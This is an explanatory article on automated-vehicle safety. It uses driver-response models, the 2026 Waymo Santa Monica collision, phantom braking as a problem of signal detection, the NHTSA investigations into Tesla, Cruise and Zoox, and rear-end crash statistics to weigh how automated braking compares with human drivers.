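Because human annotators have to mark the start and end of the evidence on video, Engström and colleagues also sketched an automatic version. A neural network trained on driving data predicts where another vehicle will be one second later. Surprise is then −log(*P*), where *P* is the probability the network gave to what actually happened. Using natural logarithms, an outcome with a probability of 50% scores 0.7 and one with a probability of 1% scores 4.6. The surprise *s* feeds a running total *A*:

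rate of change of *A* = *k* × *s* + λ × *A* + noise

Here *k* sets how much weight surprise gets, and λ makes old evidence fade. The simulated driver acts when *A* reaches 1. Engström and colleagues demonstrated this model on one simulated cut-in. They tuned it to response times that the simpler formula had produced, so the demonstration doesn't independently confirm that formula.

### Reference drivers

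A reference driver model is a mathematical model of an attentive human driver, used to judge whether a collision was avoidable. Waymo's model, NIEON ("non-impaired, eyes on conflict"), represents a driver who is never drunk, drugged or sleepy and always watches the danger as it develops. Its formula gives only the driver's response time. Waymo (2022) described a companion study that added the subsequent braking or steering.

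NIEON is better than an average driver because real drivers sometimes look away from the road. In at least 14 of the 60 events that Engström and colleagues reviewed, the driver looked away between the first surprising evidence and the response. The sample consists of crashes and near-crashes, so it probably overstates how often people look away in ordinary driving.

One model in the United Nations lane-keeping regulation describes how a careful and competent driver responds to a car cutting in ahead. This driver takes 0.4 seconds to recognise the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking, so the delay before braking is always 1.15 seconds. The deceleration then rises over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 g, or 7.6 m/s². NIEON has the same delay only when the ramp-up time, over which the danger becomes obvious, is about 1.1 seconds. If the danger is obvious at once, NIEON responds half a second sooner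 than the regulation's driver and is therefore the harder standard for a car to beat.

Whether a crash counts as the automated car's failure can depend on which reference model is used to judge it. Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*, generated simulated collisions between an automated car and another vehicle, then checked whether three reference models would have avoided them. The main model from the United Nations rules, which brakes harder as the risk grows, avoided 88.7%. A Japanese model of a careful and competent driver avoided 79.7%. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formulas for safe distances, avoided 97.1%. All three models avoided 73.8% of the collisions, none avoided 2.2%, and the results differed between models for the remaining 24%.

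### The Santa Monica collision

On 23 January 2026, at about 8:30 a.m., a driverless Waymo car struck a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. She reported minor injuries. The fullest official account so far is the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a set of preliminary findings released on 3 March.

The car had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school and was empty. It had turned left and was heading north at 17 mph (27 km/h) in clear, dry weather. Five vehicles were queuing for a stop sign in the oncoming lane. The girl got out of the last one on its far side, went towards its front and crossed quickly through the gap behind a large SUV. The Waymo car braked but hit her near its front right headlight.

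Waymo published its own account, *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), within days. The company wrote that the car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph (10 km/h) before contact. According to its "peer-reviewed model", a fully attentive human in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph (23 km/h).

The NTSB's preliminary findings confirm the 17 mph but give no impact speed or probable cause. A copy of the crash report on Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* page lists 6 mph, but Waymo wrote that report too.

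NHTSA is asking whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" given the school, the hour and the children, and whether it kept to posted speed limits, which is a different question from the one Waymo answered. The agency's opening document, *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), notes that other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby. NHTSA also asked Waymo how it maps school zones and works out the speed limit in them, but the answers appear blank in the public copy of Waymo's response. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, a later report on a separate inquiry, mentions the Santa Monica investigation but gives no outcome.

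The crash happened in a 25-mph zone, about 40 feet (12 metres) beyond the end of a 15-mph school zone. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* argues that the car was therefore probably speeding moments earlier. That is possible, but the NTSB has not found that it was. The car had turned out of a junction and may still have been accelerating. Ordinary acceleration could take it from 15 to 17 mph within a few metres of leaving the school zone.

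### Testing Waymo's comparison

Waymo ran the comparison itself and did not publish the model's name or inputs. Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who works on self-driving safety, infers that the model was NIEON or something like it. Peer review of a model covers its method but can't show that the company chose the right inputs for a later crash.

The two impact speeds allow a rough check. Suppose the car and the human both start at 17 mph and brake at a steady 7 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry road. Slowing to 6 mph takes 3.6 metres and slowing to 14 mph takes 1.3 metres. The human must therefore have started braking 2.3 metres later, or about 0.3 seconds later at 17 mph.

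This is a believable advantage for a computer, and it matters because an impact at 6 mph carries less than a fifth of the energy of one at 14 mph. But the 14 mph figure for a human driver depends heavily on when the driver brakes. On the same assumptions, a person who braked a tenth of a second sooner would have hit the girl at about 12 mph, and one who braked a tenth later at about 16 mph. When Engström and colleagues fitted their formula, two annotators could disagree by almost 0.3 seconds about when the evidence began before they had to discuss it. Waymo has far better measurements of its own crash than those annotators could get from old dashboard video, so its error may be much smaller, but 14 mph is still better read as the middle of a range.

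A larger assumption is that the human was also doing 17 mph. Koopman objects in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?* that the comparison starts when the child comes into view and leaves out whether a careful driver would already have slowed down. He writes that a child stepping out between stationary cars at a school drop-off is an ordinary event. He applies the same reasoning to a crash six days earlier, in which a Zoox robotaxi hit a car door as it opened. Zoox called the contact unavoidable, but a careful driver who had just watched someone park might have expected the door to open.

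Starting speed has a strong effect. The estimates below still assume braking of 7 m/s², with a human delay of 0.63 seconds, the shortest average the formula allows. On these assumptions, the girl was about 6 metres ahead when she appeared, and the Waymo car's delay was 0.33 seconds.

| Speed when the child appears | Waymo's car | Attentive human |
|---|---|---|
| 25 mph (limit at the crash site) | Hits at about 21 mph | Hits at 25 mph |
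| 17 mph (Waymo's figures) | Hits at 6 mph | Hits at 14 mph |
| 15 mph (limit 12 metres earlier) | Stops in time | Hits at about 10 mph |
| 12 mph | Stops in time | Stops in time |

The true distance could be different, so the pattern is more reliable than the exact figures. A human driving at 12 mph would avoid the collision that the computer, despite reacting faster, has when driving at 17 mph. The computer would probably have stopped in time from 15 mph. The girl came from the car's left and had reached its right headlight when it hit her, so a car that arrived slightly later might have missed her without stopping.

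The top row supports Waymo. William Riggs of the University of San Francisco told KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* that Waymo's cars keep to the speed limit, unlike many human drivers in school zones, and that a faster car would have done much more harm. Riggs compares the car with typical drivers, while Koopman compares it with a careful and competent one. Neither gives data on how fast people drove on that street at that hour.

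Waymo's theory of surprise somewhat supports Koopman's case. Engström and colleagues describe a driver who slows for a red light before the car ahead has braked, because the whole scene suggests that it will brake. A driver who sees a line of cars outside a school could expect children in the same way. A reference model's result therefore depends on what its user assumes the driver expected, and Waymo hasn't published its assumption for this crash. Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser at NHTSA, told Axios (*Robot vs. human*, 2026) that Waymo should release the video, partly to show what the girl was doing before she emerged.

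Waymo doesn't appear to have answered Koopman directly. In June Waymo (2026) introduced a newer reference driver called ReD, built on the simulated driver of Schumann and colleagues, which chooses between braking and swerving. The company states that ReD can also represent a competent driver who anticipates a risk and avoids the conflict. That would address much of Koopman's objection, but the announcement doesn't mention the Santa Monica crash. Schumann and colleagues tested their driver on three kinds of conflict, all of which involved another vehicle and none of which had a pedestrian emerging from behind one. Waymo is releasing the research code for non-commercial use, so outsiders could try it on the Santa Monica crash if they had the measurements.

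### Differences of kind and of degree

Unlike a human driver, a self-driving car has sensors that cover every direction for the whole journey and software that doesn't get tired or look at a phone. It also has no startle reflex, so it won't freeze or wrench the wheel in fright, though engineers can build in delays, as Uber did with its one-second pause. A driverless car also has no driver with whom a pedestrian can make eye contact to check that they have been seen.

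The difference in response speed is more one of degree than of kind. In Santa Monica it was about 0.3 seconds, by Waymo's own figures. More computing power also helps only partly. When Schumann and colleagues let their simulated driver consider ten times as many plans, its collision rate in the hardest version of the oncoming-car test fell from 82.3% to 51.6%. The remaining crashes presumably happened because extra planning can't reveal where another driver is about to go.

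A good human driver may still be more cautious than a self-driving car. Koopman told Axios that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old ones but much worse safety records. Waymo's record around school buses suggests that constant attention doesn't guarantee caution either. The Straits Times reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 violations, including one in which a Waymo car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing. Waymo issued a software fix and says it has had no citations since March 2026. But NHTSA is investigating whether the fix worked, because most of the incidents it is reviewing happened after the fix.

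Like the software, human drivers must choose between braking early and waiting to be sure they need to. In the surprise-based model, a driver with a low threshold for surprise responds quickly but sometimes brakes unnecessarily, so part of the human delay is time spent confirming that braking is needed.

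## Hard braking when there is no hazard

Software that brakes on weak evidence will sometimes brake when there is no hazard, which is known as phantom braking. The triggers can be trivial. In *Phantom Braking in Automated Vehicles*, Berge, de Winter and colleagues (2024) cite a trial of automated shuttle buses in which tall grass beside the road kept setting off the emergency brakes until someone cut it. In another trial, the shuttles often braked suddenly when cyclists overtook them.

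### Hits, misses and false alarms

Berge and colleagues explain phantom braking with signal detection theory, a general account of how to tell a real signal from noise. It sorts every decision to brake or carry on into one of four outcomes:

| | Car brakes | Car carries on |
|---|---|---|
| Real emergency | Hit | Miss |
| No emergency | False alarm (phantom braking) | Correct rejection |

The software turns its sensor data into some measure of danger and brakes when that measure passes a threshold. Real emergencies usually score higher than harmless scenes, but the two ranges overlap. A plastic bag blowing across the road may score higher than a pedestrian half hidden by a parked van. Because of this overlap, no threshold can prevent both missed emergencies and false alarms. Lowering the threshold catches more real emergencies but causes more false alarms.

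How far apart the two ranges lie is a separate matter from where the threshold sits. Signal detection theory measures the separation with a quantity called d′ ("d-prime"):

d′ = Z(hit rate) − Z(false-alarm rate)

Here Z converts a rate into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. A d′ of zero means the system does no better than chance. Berge and colleagues describe two hypothetical cars, each with a d′ of 1.65. One misses 1% of real hazards but brakes in 75% of harmless scenes, while the other misses 75% of real hazards but brakes in only 1% of harmless scenes. Both cars distinguish hazards from harmless scenes equally well and differ only in their threshold for braking.

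Real events are hard to sort into the table's four boxes because engineers disagree about when braking is necessary. Betschinske and Peters (2025), in *Improving AEBS Validation Through Objective Intervention Classification Leveraging the Prediction Divergence Principle*, found three definitions in use. One counts braking as necessary if the driver would have expected it, another if some measure of danger was high enough, and the strictest only if a collision would otherwise have been inevitable. Suppose a pedestrian steps off the kerb, the car brakes hard, and the pedestrian steps back. Most drivers would have wanted the car to brake, but under the strictest definition this was a false alarm.

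Test engineers often judge whether braking was justified by watching recordings, which can mislead them. If a car brakes for an object that doesn't exist while the traffic around it looks dangerous, a reviewer may count the braking as correct. Betschinske and Peters propose instead calculating whether the car would have hit anything if it had followed the same path but kept the acceleration it had when the software predicted a collision. They designed the method to err towards calling an intervention a false alarm.

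One study ran a simplified automatic emergency braking (AEB) system on drone recordings of real traffic. The system would never have braked in nearly 36,000 km of driving on open stretches of highway, but it would have braked 169 times in 602 km at junctions, or about once every 3.6 km. It had almost perfect information about where other road users were, so any false alarms came from its predictions. A car that brakes on an empty highway more likely has a problem with perception than with prediction.

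### What each mistake costs

The best threshold depends on how bad each mistake is. Let *p* be the probability of a collision if the car carries on, C_miss the cost of failing to brake in a real emergency and C_false the cost of braking for nothing. Assume for now that braking always prevents the collision. The expected cost of carrying on is then *p* × C_miss, and the expected cost of braking is (1 − *p*) × C_false. Braking is the better choice when:

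*p* × C_miss > (1 − *p*) × C_false

Collecting the terms in *p* gives the rule:

brake if *p* > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

If missing a hazard is 200 times as bad as a false alarm, the car should brake whenever the chance that it needs to is above a threshold of 1/201, or about 0.5%. About 99.5% of the stops it makes right at that threshold will be unnecessary, though each is still the right decision under this rule.

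The ratio of 200 is only an illustration, and the right figure changes from moment to moment. With a lorry close behind, a needless stop might be ten times as harmful because it could cause a rear-end crash, and the threshold would rise to 4.8%. If braking would remove only half the expected harm, because the pedestrian is already too close, the original threshold doubles to about 1%. The rule also covers only two options, braking fully or not at all. A car that slows gently first does less harm if the alarm is false, and it gains time to collect more evidence.

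An attentive driver can catch some of the hazards that a driver-assistance system misses, which reduces the expected harm from misses and justifies a higher threshold for braking. A driverless car has no such backup, so one would expect its designers to accept more phantom braking. Berge and colleagues think manufacturers do prefer to err towards braking, for safety and liability reasons.

### Why rare emergencies make most stops unnecessary

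Even a very accurate system can make mostly needless stops, because real emergencies are so rare. Take an invented example in which a car meets 10,000 ambiguous scenes, such as shadows, blowing rubbish and people standing near the kerb. One of them is a real emergency. The car brakes hard in 99% of real emergencies and in only 0.1% of harmless scenes. On average, this gives:

| | Car brakes hard | Car carries on | Total |
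|---|---|---|---|
| Real emergency | 0.99 | 0.01 | 1 |
| Harmless scene | 10.0 | 9,989 | 9,999 |

The car makes about 11 hard stops, of which about 10, or 91%, are unnecessary. A passenger would reasonably conclude that it usually brakes hard for nothing. But if missing a hazard is 200 times as bad as a false alarm, the car's mistakes do as much harm as about 12 false alarms, compared with 200 for a car that never braked. The software is doing well by that measure, so a high share of needless stops is weak evidence of bad design.

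The false-alarm rate would have to fall tenfold, to about 0.01%, before even half the hard stops were justified. The same effect led to the estimate that the Munich safety layer makes about 15 needless stops for each justified one.

### The Tesla investigation

On 16 February 2022, NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's Model 3 and Model Y after drivers complained that the cars braked unexpectedly at highway speeds. The investigation initially covered an estimated 416,000 cars from model years 2021 and 2022 (NHTSA, *Unexpected Brake Activation*, 2022), and 695,000 by the end. NHTSA closed it in a document dated 29 June 2026 (*Unexpected Brake Activation*, 2026) and announced the closure on 2 July (Reuters, *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking*, 2026).

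NHTSA investigated three driver assistance functions, Autopilot, Full Self-Driving and Traffic-Aware Cruise Control (Tesla's adaptive cruise control), but not automatic emergency braking (AEB). The agency writes that the unexpected braking happened only when one of the three was switched on, whereas AEB works regardless and gives audible and visible warnings when it acts. Two years earlier, NHTSA had distinguished them less sharply. Its letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID PE22-002-02* (2024), included AEB "as relevant" and listed unnecessary emergency braking among the allegations.

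Drivers typically reported losing 10 to 20 mph (16 to 32 km/h) over one to three seconds, with no vehicle ahead in their lane. Many were driving in sunshine with shadows on the road. Drivers usually pressed the accelerator to override the braking, and the cars did not stop completely or leave their lanes.

Those figures correspond to average decelerations of 1.5 to 8.9 m/s². Many of the events would therefore fall short of the 5 m/s² that defines an emergency manoeuvre under the cruder United Nations test, although they would still be alarming on an open highway. TFLcar's *Tesla Asked to Respond on Phantom Braking in Model 3 and Y* (2022) reports that one owner told NHTSA the car went from 80 to 69 mph in less than a second, so violently that "my head snapped forward". That is an average deceleration of at least 4.9 m/s².

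NHTSA's closing figures give this history of complaints:

| Period | Complaints |
|---|---|
| To the end of 2021 | 99 |
| 2022 and 2023 | About 1,016 |
| 2024 | 45 |
| 2025 | 19 |
| 2026, to late June | 3 |
| Total | 1,182 |

The figure for 2022 and 2023 is the total minus the other years, assuming all the numbers count complaints to NHTSA. The counts are a little rough, since the opening document gives 354 complaints by 16 February 2022 and the closing document gives 314 by the same day.

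NHTSA only loosely linked the braking to Tesla's mid-2021 switch from combining radar with cameras to using cameras alone, saying that Tesla's data showed "some behavior that aligned with" the change. The switch is a plausible cause, since a shadow can look like an object on camera and radar could have shown that nothing was there. But radar also produces false alarms, for instance from metal signs and bridges, and the closing document doesn't compare these cars with similar ones that kept their radar.

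The agency closed the case because it had found no collisions, complaints had dwindled and the demonstrated hazard to drivers was low. It also reasoned that the cars had stayed in their lanes and that the gap to the vehicle behind had not shrunk enough to cause a crash. It took no action against Tesla, but added that closing the investigation did not mean it had found the cars free of safety defects.

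The absence of collisions in the roughly 25,900 reports held by NHTSA and Tesla is some evidence that this kind of braking seldom leads to a crash when an alert driver can cancel it with the accelerator. Drivers who had crashed would have had more reason than most to complain. This evidence doesn't apply to driverless taxis, where nobody can cancel the braking, or to full emergency stops.

### Do fewer complaints mean fewer events?

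Complaints to a regulator are a poor measure of how often cars brake when there is no hazard. Tesla held 25,731 reports, nearly 22 times as many as NHTSA. One report could also cover many events, since drivers told NHTSA that the braking often happened repeatedly in a single drive. The closing document lists 3,547 unique vehicle identification numbers without stating which reports they belong to. If those numbers cover all the reports, about 0.5% of the cars account for every report, at roughly seven per car. The fault may have been confined to a small group of cars, or most drivers who experienced it may never have complained.

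Publicity also increased the number of complaints. NHTSA notes that complaints rose around a Tesla recall, the opening of the investigation and news coverage. Tesla released software updates in February and March 2022 to reduce the unexpected braking. Yet by 4 May, when it asked Tesla for information, NHTSA (2022) had 758 complaints, more than double the number it had when it opened the case 11 weeks earlier. Many of the drivers who complained were presumably reporting events from before the updates, after learning from the news that they could complain.

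The later decline in complaints could be misleading for similar reasons. The investigation covered a fixed group of ageing cars, and their owners may have grown used to the braking, learned to press the accelerator or stopped using the functions. Someone who complained in 2022 and got no answer had little reason to complain again. Still, complaints fell from hundreds a year to three in six months, and these reasons probably can't explain all of such a steep fall. The updates and later ones probably did reduce the braking, but it is impossible to tell from the complaints by how much.

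A better measure would be the number of sudden slowdowns per million kilometres driven with the system on. Reviewers would check a sample for real hazards. Some of the material exists in 148 clips already classed as false-positive slowdowns. In its 2024 letter, NHTSA asked Tesla for the speed, duration and peak deceleration in each clip, but the closing document gives none of these measurements.

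### Injuries to test drivers

Hard braking can injure people inside the car even without a collision. In 2026 the news site TechCrunch examined injury records from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the US workplace-safety regulator, for people who test cars for Waymo and Zoox. SlashGear's *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised* puts the total at 24 or more injuries from sudden braking and swerving in 2024 and 2025, including whiplash and sprains.

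According to BGR's *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars*, Transdev, a contractor that employs test drivers for Waymo, reported 11 injuries in 2025, mostly from aggressive braking. One driver in Phoenix could not work for more than 150 days after the car braked for an unexplained reason. In at least two other cases, the car braked hard for no clear reason. Zoox drivers described repeated abrupt stops, some for road debris that wasn't there, and told TechCrunch that the cars were still braking too hard in July 2026.

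Some of the stops had a different cause: an internal fault shut down the automated system, and the car stopped suddenly. Zoox drivers call this a "nogo" event. It feels like phantom braking to the person in the car, but better detection of pedestrians or debris would not prevent it.

Waymo replied that safety was its main priority and pointed to the tens of millions of miles its cars had driven with human operators on board. Zoox said that it took injuries to workers seriously, that hard braking was sometimes necessary and that the injuries were minimal compared with the millions of miles its test cars had driven.

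Zoox has a point, since an injury record doesn't show whether there was a hazard. But neither company's mileage shows how often its cars brake without one. The records include only stops that hurt an employee, and most needless stops presumably hurt nobody. They also leave out passengers, who may be riding with more mature software but don't have a test driver's training. A rising injury count doesn't prove that the cars are getting worse, either. Gizmodo's *Waymo, Zoox Vehicles Still Causing Injuries to Test Drivers* reports that injuries rose significantly as the companies, Waymo in particular, expanded into new cities and drove more test miles. To calculate a rate of hard braking, we would need the number of hard stops and the distance driven in the same cars over the same period.

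According to the records, a false alarm can keep someone off work for months even when no car is following. A designer who treats needless stops as only an annoyance will set the braking threshold too low.

### Better perception or a higher threshold

A manufacturer can reduce phantom braking by improving the car's perception or by raising the threshold. In the invented example with 10,000 scenes, the car has a d′ of about 5.4. The table shows what happens if engineers raise the threshold or improve perception enough to bring d′ to about 6.0. It assumes danger scores follow bell curves of equal width, which real scores may not do at such extremes.

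| Change | Real emergencies missed | Needless stops per 10,000 harmless scenes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 10 |
| Higher threshold, same perception | 4.5% | 1 |
| Better perception, used to cut false alarms | 1% | 1 |
| Better perception, used to cut misses | 0.16% | 10 |

Passengers would notice the same tenfold drop in phantom braking in the second and third rows, but the car in the second row misses more than four times as many emergencies. Even so, if a miss is 200 times as bad as a false alarm, the second row's higher threshold leads to slightly less total harm than the original one. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad, the total harm more than doubles. In the last row, perception has improved as much as in the third, yet passengers would notice no change in phantom braking.

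A delay before braking can have the same effect as a higher threshold. Uber's one-second pause guarded against false alarms, but it also held back the brakes in real emergencies.

NHTSA describes Tesla's 2022 updates only as programming changes that affected unexpected deceleration, which could mean either better perception or a higher threshold for braking. Finding out which would require counting both false alarms and misses on the same version of the software, and the complaints cover only false alarms. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers a separate investigation, opened in October 2024, into whether Full Self-Driving fails to detect that poor visibility has impaired it and to warn the driver. Those collisions are closer to misses, but calculating a miss rate would also require the number of emergencies in which the cars did brake.

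## What drivers behind can anticipate

A needless stop is mostly a nuisance on an empty road, but it can cause a crash when another car is close behind. A stop for a real hazard can too. The driver behind can protect against this by leaving a gap, but has to choose its size without knowing how hard the car ahead might brake.

### The gap a follower needs

Suppose two cars are in the same lane and the one in front, the leader, brakes to a standstill. The follower carries on at full speed while its driver reacts, and then brakes too. From the moment the leader brakes, the follower therefore covers its reaction distance plus its own stopping distance. The leader also moves forward as it stops, which gives the follower that much more road. The gap has to cover the difference:

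gap needed = *v*_F × τ + *v*_F²/(2*b*_F) − *v*_L²/(2*b*_L)

Here *v*_F and *v*_L are the speeds of the follower and the leader, *b*_F and *b*_L are their decelerations, and τ is the following driver's reaction time. If both cars have the same speed and brake equally hard, the last two terms cancel, leaving only the reaction distance. This is why road authorities can express safe following as a time headway.

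Suppose one car follows another at 15 m/s (54 km/h) with an 18-metre gap, a time headway of 1.2 seconds. The follower's driver reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes at 7 m/s². The follower covers 22.5 metres before braking and 16.1 metres while braking, or 38.6 metres in all. If the leader brakes at 4 m/s², it stops in 28.1 metres, so the follower needs a gap of about 10.5 metres and the 18 metres are enough. If the leader brakes at 8 m/s², it stops in 14.1 metres. The follower then needs a gap of 24.5 metres, so it hits the stationary leader at about 9.5 m/s (34 km/h).

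| Leader's deceleration | Gap needed | Result with an 18 m gap |
|---|---|---|
| 2 m/s² | 3.2 m | No collision |
| 4 m/s² | 10.5 m | No collision |
| 5 m/s² | 16.1 m | No collision |
| 6 m/s² | 19.8 m | Hits at 5.0 m/s (18 km/h) |
| 8 m/s² | 24.5 m | Hits at 9.5 m/s (34 km/h) |

In the first two rows the cars come closest while both are still moving, and the figures allow for this.

The follower runs out of room when the leader brakes at more than about 5.5 m/s², only just above the 5 m/s² threshold for an emergency manoeuvre under the United Nations rules. Someone who has kept this gap for years behind drivers who brake at 3 or 4 m/s² has had no reason to think it too short.

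### The rule for automated cars

An automated car that follows another vehicle has the same problem. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed a set of rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. The three worked at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving technology, and wanted to turn the legal duty to take reasonable care into mathematics. Their minimum distance to a car ahead is, in the symbols used above:

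minimum distance = *v*_F × τ + ½ × *a* × τ² + (*v*_F + *a* × τ)²/(2*b*_F) − *v*_L²/(2*b*_L)

A negative result counts as zero. The new quantity, *a*, is the highest rate at which the follower might accelerate before it responds. If *a* is zero, the formula is the same as the one for the human follower. If the follower might be accelerating at 2 m/s² when the leader brakes at 8 m/s², the distance in the example rises from 24.5 to 33.8 metres.

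The other symbols now stand for worst cases, with *b*_L the hardest the leader might brake and *b*_F the least the follower is sure to manage. The proof assumes that *b*_F is smaller than *b*_L. Once the two cars have slowed to the same speed, the leader becomes the slower one, so the gap shrinks until both have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest at either the start or the end, and if there is space between the cars at both moments, they never touch.

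When the gap falls below the minimum, the follower may accelerate at no more than *a* during its response time. It must then brake at *b*_F or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. Every dangerous episode during the journey starts with a gap just large enough for this response, so none ends in a collision. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a later formal verification of the rules, restates this result for two cars travelling in the same direction as a theorem about a formal model.

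The guarantee depends on the leader never braking harder than *b*_L. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that the follower can't know how hard the car in front can brake, and that the proof fails if the assumed figure is too low. Assuming a very high figure is impractical because, at the extreme, the follower has to treat every car ahead as if it could stop dead, which in the example means a gap of 38.6 metres, or 2.6 seconds. The researchers want regulators to choose reasonable values. Human drivers make the same assumption informally, from experience of how cars usually brake, but that experience is a poor guide to an automated car that brakes harder than people usually do.

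The rules give the car in front almost no duty towards the one behind. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues considered requiring the front car to speed up a little when another approaches fast from behind. They rejected the idea because the front car might have to accelerate for the vehicle behind and brake for the one ahead at the same time. Without that duty, the software can calculate an acceleration limit for each nearby vehicle separately and obey the strictest. This makes the rules easier to compute and to prove, but the car behind has to deal with whatever the car in front does.

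### Cues further up the road

The reaction time of 1.5 seconds is an assumption, and a small change in it can affect whether the cars collide. When the leader brakes at 8 m/s², the follower in the example avoids the crash if its driver reacts within 1.07 seconds. Whether the driver reacts that quickly depends a good deal on what they could see before the brake lights came on.

Suppose a child runs into the road in full view of both drivers. The driver behind still takes 1.5 seconds to brake, but that time starts when the child appears. The human driver in front also needs time to react, which shortens the delay between the two. If the driver in front takes one second, the driver behind starts braking only half a second later and needs a gap of just 9.5 metres.

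An automated leader removes most of that head start. If it brakes 0.3 seconds after the child appears, roughly the delay implied by Waymo's figures for Santa Monica, the follower brakes 1.2 seconds later than the leader, now needs 20 metres, and hits the leader at about 19 km/h. The quick reaction is good for the child, and it may also let the car brake less hard, which would help the follower. If the car brakes fully anyway, the driver behind is worse off.

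When the car brakes for something that isn't there, the driver behind has no hazard to see beforehand. The first sign is the brake lights, which show that the car is braking but not how hard. The driver then has to judge the deceleration from how fast the car ahead seems to grow. The surprise-based model of Engström and colleagues can be used to roughly estimate how long this takes. If a car 1.8 metres wide brakes at 8 m/s² from 18 metres ahead, its image is widening fast enough after about 0.8 seconds to complete the evidence the model requires, which gives an average response time of about 1.0 seconds.

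An average attentive driver would therefore stop with less than a metre to spare. But many drivers are slower than average, and the formula tends to underestimate response times. It also leaves out drivers who are looking away. *Analyzing Rear-End Collision Risk Relevant to Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) describes a simulation of a human driver following an automated car that stops in its lane. The simulation includes both time headway and glances off the road, because a driver's risk depends on the combination. The article notes that few studies have looked at human drivers hitting automated cars from behind.

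Drivers may also find an automated car's ordinary braking harder to match than a human driver's. In *Preventing Crashes in Mixed Traffic with Automated and Human-Driven Vehicles*, Sharma, Talebpour and colleagues (2020) put 48 people in a driving simulator. Half followed a car that braked at a constant rate at each stop sign, as the researchers assumed an automated car would. The other half followed a car that reproduced the braking of real drivers. Overall, the participants' braking differed significantly from the lead car's in the first group but not in the second.

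The evidence is thin. Sharma and colleagues found no significant difference in deceleration in either group when they compared each braking pattern separately. Participants stayed much closer to the supposed automated car, at an average of 24.6 metres compared with 46.1, but that car also pulled away very gently after each stop, which would bunch the traffic behind it. It never braked harder than 3.25 m/s², so the experiment did not test emergency manoeuvres.

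### Cruise and Zoox

In 2022 NHTSA opened an investigation into Cruise, then a robotaxi company owned by General Motors. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2022) describes cars that braked inappropriately hard and cars that stopped and would not move. Both problems made the cars unexpected obstacles for other road users.

NHTSA had three reports of hard braking. In each, the automated system was responding to another road user who was approaching quickly from behind and who then hit the back of the car. A human supervisor was on board every time. The driver behind could hardly have anticipated the braking, because nothing on the road ahead had prompted it.

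Braking is usually the wrong response in that situation. Suppose the follower in the example is doing 20 m/s and the leader 15 m/s. The follower needs a gap of about 9 metres to react and slow down safely if the leader maintains its speed, but 44.5 metres if the leader brakes at 8 m/s².

NHTSA closed the investigation in August 2024, after Cruise had recalled 1,194 vehicles to update their software. Cruise's driverless cars had been out of service since October 2023, when the company withdrew them after one dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, so the updated software never had a long trial in driverless cars on public roads.

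In May 2024 NHTSA opened an investigation covering about 500 Zoox vehicles, after two crashes in which a Zoox car braked suddenly and a motorcyclist ran into the back of it. The riders had minor injuries. In 2025 Zoox recalled 258 vehicles over unexpected hard braking and updated their software, and NHTSA closed the investigation.

Five crashes are too few to establish how often this happens, but they show that NHTSA was willing to treat a car's braking as a possible safety defect even though another road user had hit the car. The formula also understates the danger to motorcyclists, because it assumes that the follower can brake at 7 m/s² without trouble. A rider who brakes that hard in surprise may lose control, and has no car body to protect them if they hit the car ahead.

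### Striking and struck

If automated cars often brake in ways that drivers behind can't anticipate, crash data should show other vehicles running into them unusually often. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) compared crashes of automated cars in the United States, taken from the reports that companies must file with NHTSA, with a national sample of police-reported crashes. After removing duplicates and out-of-scope crashes, Jang had 2,450 automated-car crashes, 828 of them from 2021 to 2024, the years the national sample covered.

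Most companies don't publish how far their cars drive, so Jang couldn't calculate crash rates for all of them. The study used a method called quasi-induced exposure instead. In a rear-end crash between two cars, one strikes and the other is struck. If drivers run into cars more or less at random, a type of car that makes up 2% of traffic should be the struck car in about 2% of these crashes. The number of times others hit it then stands in for how much it drives, and the measure is:

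ratio = times it was the striking car ÷ times it was the struck car

Human-driven cars are the striking car as often as the struck car, a ratio of 1.000. For driverless cars, Jang found a ratio of 0.121 (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.23), or about one crash as the striking car for every eight as the struck car. This figure covers only crashes that involved an injury, a tow or an airbag. Under other definitions of a reportable crash, the ratio ranged from 0.077 to 0.150. Without the company that dominates the data, it was 0.143, but so few crashes remained that the interval widened to between 0 and 0.45.

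Jang used coded data on where the vehicles touched to identify which car struck the other, since the companies' written accounts tend to play down a car's role as the striking vehicle. The result also fits a 2017 analysis that Jang cites, which found that most crashes in early Californian test reports were rear-end collisions with an automated car that was stationary or barely moving.

A fleet can have a low ratio because it rarely hits other cars or because they often hit it. Suppose a fleet hits other cars 10 times and they hit it 50 times, a ratio of 0.2. If the fleet starts braking abruptly and other cars now hit it 100 times, the ratio falls to 0.1. The fleet looks twice as good, but it hits other cars as often as before and causes more crashes behind it.

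Jang recognises this weakness and offers a check. In several other kinds of crash, automated cars were stationary at impact far more often than human-driven ones (65% against 6% in sideswipes between vehicles going the same way, for example). In rear-end crashes, they were stationary less often (52% against 65%). Jang concludes that the data don't show that abrupt braking contributed to rear-end crashes.

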